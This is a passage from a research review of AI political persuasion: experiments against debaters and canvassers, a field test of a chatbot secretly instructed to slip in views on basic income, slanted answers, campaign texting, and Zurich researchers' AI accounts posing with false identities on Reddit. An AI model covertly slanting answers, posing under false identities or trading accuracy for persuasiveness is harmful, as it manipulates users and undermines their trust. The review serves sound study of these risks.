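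The most persuasive commercial model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 moved them 9.1. In conversations that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. A 26.5-point shift would take someone from 30 to about 56, or from disagreement to mild agreement.

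These figures are for AIs instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views much more when instructed to argue a side than when they discussed a topic in their own way. An ordinary chat about politics therefore probably has a much smaller effect.

In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model changed people's views more than only reading a 200-word message by the same model. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their studies were smaller, and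 reliably detecting a three-point difference takes many participants.

When the researchers asked people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect was left.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Persuasiveness grows slowly with the size of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power in training adds 1.6 points, and a hundred times more adds 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points. So a routine product update can change a model's persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

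**Selecting replies.** The post-training method that worked was the reward model, which picks the draft reply it predicts will be most persuasive from at least twelve. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he opposes a new railway because of the cost. One draft might compare the cost with that of a motorway, another might describe a town that a railway revived, and a third might question his figures. The chatbot sends the draft with the highest predicted effect on him, then repeats the process after his next message.

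Picking the best of twelve answers added 2.3 points to the open models' effect, which was 7.3 points without it. It added only about 0.6 points for the commercial models, which started from 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts were too alike for picking among them to help much.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, shifted views by 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simplest instruction. They were moral reframing (tying a policy to values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the person's own views and listening).

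Models were generally more persuasive when their instructions made them state more checkable facts. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

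There are at least three possible reasons why more facts would persuade more, which Hackenburg and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper on expert persuaders:

- Each fact adds a little weight to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that this person cares about.
- People take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The data can't show which of these explanations is right. This matters because someone who changes their mind for either of the first two reasons could be responding to the arguments themselves. The third is a shortcut that a persuader can exploit by making many weak arguments, which is much closer to manipulation.

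The importance of facts may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use facts on newer models. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it made GPT-5 less persuasive. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points when told only to persuade, and by 11 when told to use facts.

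Chen and colleagues had another AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten techniques. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift people's views further. Conversations in which the AI urged some action, such as calling a state representative, did shift them further, and GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the plain instruction. But an AI may have urged action because the person was already being persuaded, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised instruction provides. Overall, supplying facts often seems to be the best single technique, but some recent models seem to do better when they choose their own.

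Tailoring an AI's messages to each person added little to their persuasive effect in two studies, despite long-standing worries that political campaigns could exploit what they know about each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the messages. They showed the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that came with personal data, and trained the reward model on such data. The data included age, gender, ideology and party. On average, personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the person.

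A likely explanation is that the chatbot can do most of the tailoring from the conversation itself. The man who opposes the railway says he is worried about the cost, and the chatbot can answer that without knowing his age or how he votes. But the experiments used the sort of data a survey collects, and did not test what an assistant could do with years of a user's private conversations.

### Why accuracy fell

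Most of the models' claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The trouble is that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
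| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts | Rose | From 78% to 62% |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts (third experiment) | Rose | From 82% to 72% |
| Adding the reward model to open models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 one | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 percentage points |

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before, but that test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive.

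So the falsehoods look like a by-product of the demand for facts. A model that has to produce 25 facts for one side of an argument may run out of facts it knows well and add claims that only sound right. Selecting replies with a reward model doesn't prevent this, because the reward model predicts only how much a reply will change someone's views. People don't prevent it either. In the 2026 experiments, whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

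This makes it harder for a sincere actor to avoid misleading people. The foundation director in the earlier example moved towards manipulation through two decisions that she could have refused. But if she only asks her staff to keep whichever replies change the most minds, her assistant could become less truthful without anyone deciding that it should. She would have to measure accuracy separately to find out.

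In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

### Voters and candidates

The British experiments mostly concerned policies, on which many people have no firm view. People's choice between candidates should be harder to influence. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk for three to five rounds with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

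In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less, and by more than video adverts typically achieve. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. On the ballot measure, Petrova (2025) reports a shift of nearly 15 points among sceptics in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. That large shift fits older research on campaigns, which found that voters are easier to persuade when they can't follow a party label.

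Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's character, which again suggests that facts persuade. But in each country the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the right, even though the researchers had told it to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". So an operator who gives both sides' chatbots the same instructions to be truthful could still mislead one side's audience more than the other's.

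These results seem to conflict with the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact late in a general election, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers visited people uninvited, whereas participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments had agreed to a conversation and knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Against champion debaters

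Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is better at persuasion than a skilled person with the same amount of time, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. The first three concerned ten British policy questions. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

In the first experiment, the AI faced three groups: a representative sample of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more for each conversation in which they did well against the AI. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000.

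For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They also saw their own earlier conversations, marked with how much each person's views had changed, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. In the third experiment, the participants were 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

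| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows compare people with the AI's average across all three experiments, but the last row uses only the AI's results from the second experiment. When each round is compared separately, the debaters' deficit fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. Their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI's average. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

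The second experiment also tested an AI limited to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

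The AI's advantage in these experiments seems to come from how much it can say, not from special insight into people. That is reassuring, since it gives no hint of an argument that nobody could resist. But human persuaders can't match the AI's output through practice, because nobody can type 300 words in a second.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies they made between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones. The researchers also limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

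The text format also suits the AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for an answer, and canvassers normally work face to face. The result is strong evidence about text chats between strangers, which campaigns do use, but debaters and canvassers might do better in person.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. On average the AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but results varied widely between studies. In one of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the AI was more persuasive than ordinary people who were paid to persuade.

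The review stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and most of what it covered was already old. Of its twelve comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models from before or around the launch of ChatGPT. Seven tested a single written message, which gives an AI no chance to answer objections. It also removes the AI's advantage in speed, because a human author can take as long as they like.

Almost half the participants came from one project at Yale University. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Claude with videos and campaign adverts made by people. In the first experiment, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale and a video of a teacher moved them 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 0.2.

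The chatbot's instructions in that study drew on training materials for canvassers and told it to listen actively, show vulnerability and build rapport. This approach was much like the deep canvassing that did badly in the British experiments. The chatbot also wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation.

The 2026 Yale study involved 19,145 people and seven newer models, and its chatbots changed views more than the adverts did. The typical chatbot wrote between 600 and 760 words. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20 percentage points, while a short video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and about 6. The second comparison is less certain because a technical fault blanked out the video, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate its effect from their 2025 data.

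The newer studies therefore differ from the older ones in the model, the instructions, the format and the amount of text, and nobody has fully separated the effects of these changes. The experiment with the slowed AI suggests that the amount of text explains much of the difference in results. If so, some older models might have done better with different instructions. The comparison with adverts also depends on both time and skill. A chatbot that has someone's attention for seven exchanges has far more time to persuade them than a 30-second film, and a campaign would have to pay for that time.

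### From opinions to actions

The sceptics point out that a change of opinion may not lead to action. Two sets of experiments have measured what people did, and the AI had a clear effect in both.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments conducted with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. The researchers had AI models talk to 14,779 people about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Anyone who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

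The most effective strategies for changing opinions differed from the most effective ones for getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by almost 24.

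This seems to be because the two effects happen to different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The rise in signing may be more useful to a political movement, since nobody has to change sides. It also weakens the idea that settled views protect people against AI persuasion, because here the AI makes use of views people already hold.

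Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between strategies' effects on opinion and their effects on behaviour, and conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. Such studies probably are a poor guide to which technique changes behaviour most, but the missing correlation is weak evidence by itself. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, and their effects on signing differed by less than eight percentage points, so a real relationship would be easy to miss.

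The fourth experiment with expert persuaders asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the 18 canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so facts can prompt action when they are about that action.

### Paid attention, stated views and small stakes

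Everyone in these experiments had volunteered for paid research. In the British studies they earned about £12 an hour, and conversations with the expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. Many participants in the 2025 experiments kept talking well after they could have stopped, so people seem to tolerate such conversations once they have started. We can infer little from this about how many would start one unpaid, and people who avoid political arguments may also react differently to these conversations.

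The main measure was the opinion people gave within minutes of hearing the argument. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted, or agreed for the moment with a case they had no time to answer. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people in September 2026, five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again.

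After ten months, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Politeness towards a researcher would hardly last that long, so at least part of the change was real. The conspiracy experiments, where the effect held for two months, may be an exception to this fading because they corrected a specific factual belief.

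How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election can benefit from most of the 12.9 points. A sincere persuader who wants people to hold a value for life gets closer to 1.9 points from each conversation and would have to keep talking to them. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would increase the effect, keep it from fading, or bore people.

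The actions the researchers measured also required little sacrifice. A signature takes a minute, the bonus was money people had not had before the study, and nobody in these studies had to risk a job, a friendship or their health on what the AI had told them. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

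Participants also heard only one side, usually without the warnings about bias that can make an AI less persuasive.

Finally, the human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. That is the right comparison for a canvasser or a call centre, but most people who change someone's mind already know that person. An AI that out-argues a world champion in a text chat might still persuade less well than a sister or an old friend, and these experiments did not test that.

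## Whether the effect carries over from experiments to populations

Outside paid experiments, people mostly use AI assistants for help with things other than politics. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment in August and September 2026 to find out how much a persuader could influence these users.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment in three randomly chosen groups:

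- 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

The model had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects.

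Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

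Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Other political subjects would have given it fewer chances, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

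The lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once, it would still be only 0.068 standard deviations for each of them, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered many openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as people whose chats had offered few, but their views moved no further. Passing remarks are probably not very persuasive. The typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the typical open one.

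The effect may also have faded between remarks. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and people who talk about money that often may differ from the rest.

A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but more users would notice. Even this mild version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other groups, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so we can't tell whether they would otherwise have left.

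The experiment is good evidence against one plan, secretly instructing an assistant to slip a political opinion into conversations about other subjects. It tested one policy for eight weeks, using a chatbot that participants had known for a month and knew was part of a study. Velez and colleagues expect a more divisive issue to give even smaller effects. But they deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the model to persuade, which a company with its own model could do.

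Open argument can change minds outside a paid study when people seek it out. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some accounts used false identities, including one that posed as a rape victim, so it is hard to say how much the arguments themselves contributed. Few people go looking to have their minds changed, so a campaign would also have to reach people who aren't seeking debate.

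### How many voters answer

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have neglected how many people a message reaches. The 2026 midterms provided some data on reach for chatbots that canvass by text message. Usually a person writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

Few voters reply to AI campaign texts. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. In a Wisconsin court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and a little under 1% replied, according to figures the group gave Wisconsin Public Radio. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, put the reply rate at 5% to 10% and said that 10% to 20% of those who reply go on to exchange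 ten or more texts. But it also counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, which is about 1%. The higher rate may count each voter once over several texts, and the firm has a commercial interest in quoting it.

Campaigns are still using chatbots to text voters despite low reply rates. Convos, another texting firm, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about fifty by the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots as one more way to make voters feel listened to.

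Phone calls might hold people's attention better than texts. Researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities had an AI telephone about 4,300 American adults. In a call of two to three minutes, GPT-4o asked for the person's view on spending on either defence or help for the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view (Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026, a Russian newspaper report). On average, people moved towards the AI's side, more so on defence. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice would persuade better, and *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it made no meaningful difference.

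This extends the laboratory finding from typing to speech, where *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) calls comparisons of voice agents with humans and with text agents "sparse". The study can't show how many people would stay on the line if a campaign called them, because the researchers had told participants in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, whereas a campaign would be calling strangers.

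Voters also start conversations with chatbots themselves, which costs a campaign nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was undecided in the mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Anthropic's Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. About half of American adults now use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. But in a May 2026 survey in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 15% of voters said they were likely to use one to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles.

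Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues quote, look even smaller. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom to vote for. But a small share of conversations can involve a fair number of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 50 in the five weeks before an election. If election questions were spread evenly among users, the chance that at least one of those 50 concerned the election would be 1 − 0.9949⁵⁰, or about 23%. The true share of users is probably lower, since some people ask about politics repeatedly and most never do. Those who ask repeatedly also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are the hardest to change.

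### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but this comparison depends heavily on one assumption.

To estimate the cost of persuading someone with the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram adverts inviting people to talk to it. This led to 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. In their experiment, a conversation had raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points when measured a month later, so persuading one person takes about 20 conversations and costs about $74. The cost fell to $53 when they paid people $1 to talk, and to $48 when they recruited people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

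The ordinary method was an unskippable video advert, which costs about 5 cents per view. In the experiment, a video had worked about as well as the chatbot, but people at home pay less attention than paid participants. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

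The table shows the cost per persuaded voter when both methods keep the same share of their effect:

| Share of the effect that survives | Video advert | Chatbot, recruited by unpaid invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the advert's $100 from the bottom row and the chatbot's $74 from the top row. Treating the two differently may be justified, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is attentive and someone waiting for a video may not be. But if the median expert is right about adverts, they cost $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs more than that even if it keeps its whole effect. Newer chatbots are more persuasive than adverts in experiments, but by much less than 74 times, which is how much more they cost per person reached.

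Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and conclude that ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to expand. Of 8,253 people who saw their paid invitation, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, inviting 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 persuaded people. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy a month later, not voting differently.

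### From a million texts to changed votes

Suppose a campaign texts a million people who plan to vote for its opponent, and an AI answers everyone who replies.

1. Each text reaches a different person, and 1.7% reply, as in the campaign that Tadepalli cites. That makes 17,000 people.
2. Of those, 15% have a proper conversation, the middle of Vector Political's range. That leaves 2,550 people. Shorter exchanges change nobody's mind.
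3. The conversation wins over 5% of them, the effect that Chen and colleagues found on a policy after a month. That is about 130 people.
4. Everyone votes, the opponent doesn't respond, the texts put nobody off the candidate, and nobody repeats the arguments to friends.

The campaign gains 130 votes and the opponent loses 130, so the margin moves by 260 votes in a million, or 0.026 percentage points. Other assumptions give very different answers:

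| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Repliers who have a proper conversation | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Conversations that change a vote | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Votes changed per million texts | 9 | about 130 | 4,000 |

Under the assumptions in the generous column, the margin would move by 0.8 points, enough to decide a close race. That column combines the highest reply rate that a vendor quotes with roughly the effect that the field experiment's open conversation had on support for basic income immediately afterwards. A vote for a senator in the last week of a campaign is much harder to change than support for basic income, so the true effect in such a race probably lies between the first two columns. The effect on a ballot measure that few people have thought about could be closer to the third.

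Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that ordinary campaign contact changes the vote of one in 800 people contacted. At that rate, a million contacts would change 1,250 votes, although their data are also consistent with no effect. Texting may still be worth the money because a text costs far less than a visit to someone's door.

### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli tries to infer the effect of AI persuasion from election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. He reasons that if the adverts had changed minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, and the Republicans lost heavily.

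Spending on AI-generated adverts doesn't measure how much extra persuasion voters received. Many of these adverts probably replaced ones that a film crew would have made, and there is little reason to expect them to be much more persuasive. The experiments that found large effects tested conversations, and an advert can't answer a viewer's objections.

Polls would also have picked up any changes of mind that came before them. Only later changes, in the last days of the campaign, could show up as a polling error, and that error has other causes, such as pollsters misjudging who would vote. Warshaw and colleagues estimate that a campaign gains about one point by running 5,000 more television adverts than its opponent. A four-point error in the other direction could easily hide an effect of that size. Campaigns may also spend most where they expect to lose, which would make effective adverts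 look useless.

The midterms are evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If AI-made adverts could swing elections by ten points, somebody would probably have noticed, and Tadepalli reports that the campaigns admitted the adverts weren't very effective. Smaller effects would be harder to notice, but a party could test for them by choosing at random which districts get a chatbot and then comparing the votes, as political scientists have long done with canvassing.

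### Whom covert operations reached

Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on foreign influence operations that it caught using its models. Its first report graded five of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads. None scored above two, even though such operations might be expected to get more out of AI than campaigns do, since they don't need to respect voters or the law. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

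The latest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one that both reached further than fake accounts usually do. The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, and that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operators may have exaggerated to please their superiors, but OpenAI's own investigation found that the campaigns aimed at established media seemed to have reached wider audiences than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

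AI text seems to have done little of the persuading in the Russian and Iranian operations. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write reports on their activities for their superiors. The Iranian articles found readers because they appeared in real outlets that already had an audience.

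These reports measure audiences, and people may read a story without believing it. They also cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI detected, so they would leave out the best-hidden operations and those running on models that anyone can download. The reports show that cheap text doesn't attract an audience by itself, as the sceptics predicted, but they can't rule out that some operation has found one.

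### Slanted answers and writing aids

An assistant doesn't have to change the subject to influence people. It can wait for a question and slant the answer.

Velez and colleagues tested this in July 2026, before the main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and randomly gave 4,423 people one of two versions. One argued that social media is good for mental health, favoured sources that agreed, and mentioned harms only if the user raised them. The other gave both sides. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, indistinguishable from zero.

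A few slanted answers can therefore have about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks, if people ask about the subject. Participants in the experiment were paid to ask. Outside it, an assistant would have to wait for users to raise the subject, but over a year many people do ask about their health, children or money. The slant was also hard to notice because each user saw only one version.

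The slanted version's longest-lasting effect was to make people who used it less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations for eight weeks. This may be because people are reminded less often of what scientists think than of their own experience with social media. But the question was one of five, and the researchers hadn't registered the test in advance.

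Writing aids work differently, because they suggest words that people adopt as their own. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards (cited in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, 2025).

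If that happens in ordinary use, the effect could spread beyond the writer, because people who read a slanted suggestion in an email or a school essay take it for the writer's own opinion. But most writing isn't about contested questions, and someone writing about a subject they care about can easily reject a suggestion. The experiment measured opinions straight after the writing, so it can't show whether they lasted.

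### Effects over years

People will use assistants for much longer than eight weeks, but the available evidence suggests that the covert effect would not keep growing. Weekly surveys in the field experiment found no sign of growth, and the effect of the slanted answers on social media had almost disappeared after nine weeks. If the effect of old remarks fades as fast as new ones add to it, a year of covert persuasion would shift people about as much as eight weeks did, by 0.034 standard deviations. Without any fading, the effect would reach about 0.22 after a year, more than half the effect of the open conversation.

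However, the weekly surveys were too imprecise to rule out slow growth. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the last one to see whether the effects persisted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

A short experiment also holds fixed some things that could change over years. The users in the field experiment were adults, most of whom had formed their politics without AI. A child who first hears about taxes or religion from an assistant has no earlier view to weigh against what it says. People's trust in an assistant could grow as it proves right about other things, or collapse after one scandal. In the experiment, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to change their views somewhat more than people who didn't, but the difference could easily have been chance.

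The effect would also be harder to measure in a population. An experiment compares people who used an assistant with people who didn't, but if most of a country comes to use two or three assistants, few non-users will be left to compare them with. Those non-users will differ from users in age, income and politics, and they will hear the assistants' arguments from friends anyway. Surveys could then show a gradual change in opinion but not its cause.

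A company that runs an assistant could avoid much of this by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and tracking their opinions for years. The companies that could cause a slow effect are therefore also the best able to measure it. Outsiders can ask an assistant the same questions every month and record how its answers change, but they can't see who received those answers or what those people came to believe.

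## What powerful actors have done so far

If the temptation claim is right, we would expect people who believe in a cause to already be using AI to persuade others, and to justify this by the good it does. Some known cases fit that prediction, but others look more like ordinary business or statecraft, and in one case it isn't clear that AI wrote anything.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. This broke the forum's rules, but the researchers thought their purpose was good. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models wrote sixteen replies to each post, and another AI picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

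Replies from models that saw only the post earned deltas 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for models that also had the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI had guessed from their earlier posts. Personal details therefore added almost nothing, as in the British experiments. A model trained on comments that had won deltas earned them 9% of the time, and human commenters earned them 3% of the time.

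These rates may overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were still available, and people may have deleted their posts for reasons related to the replies. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. A delta can also mark a small concession.

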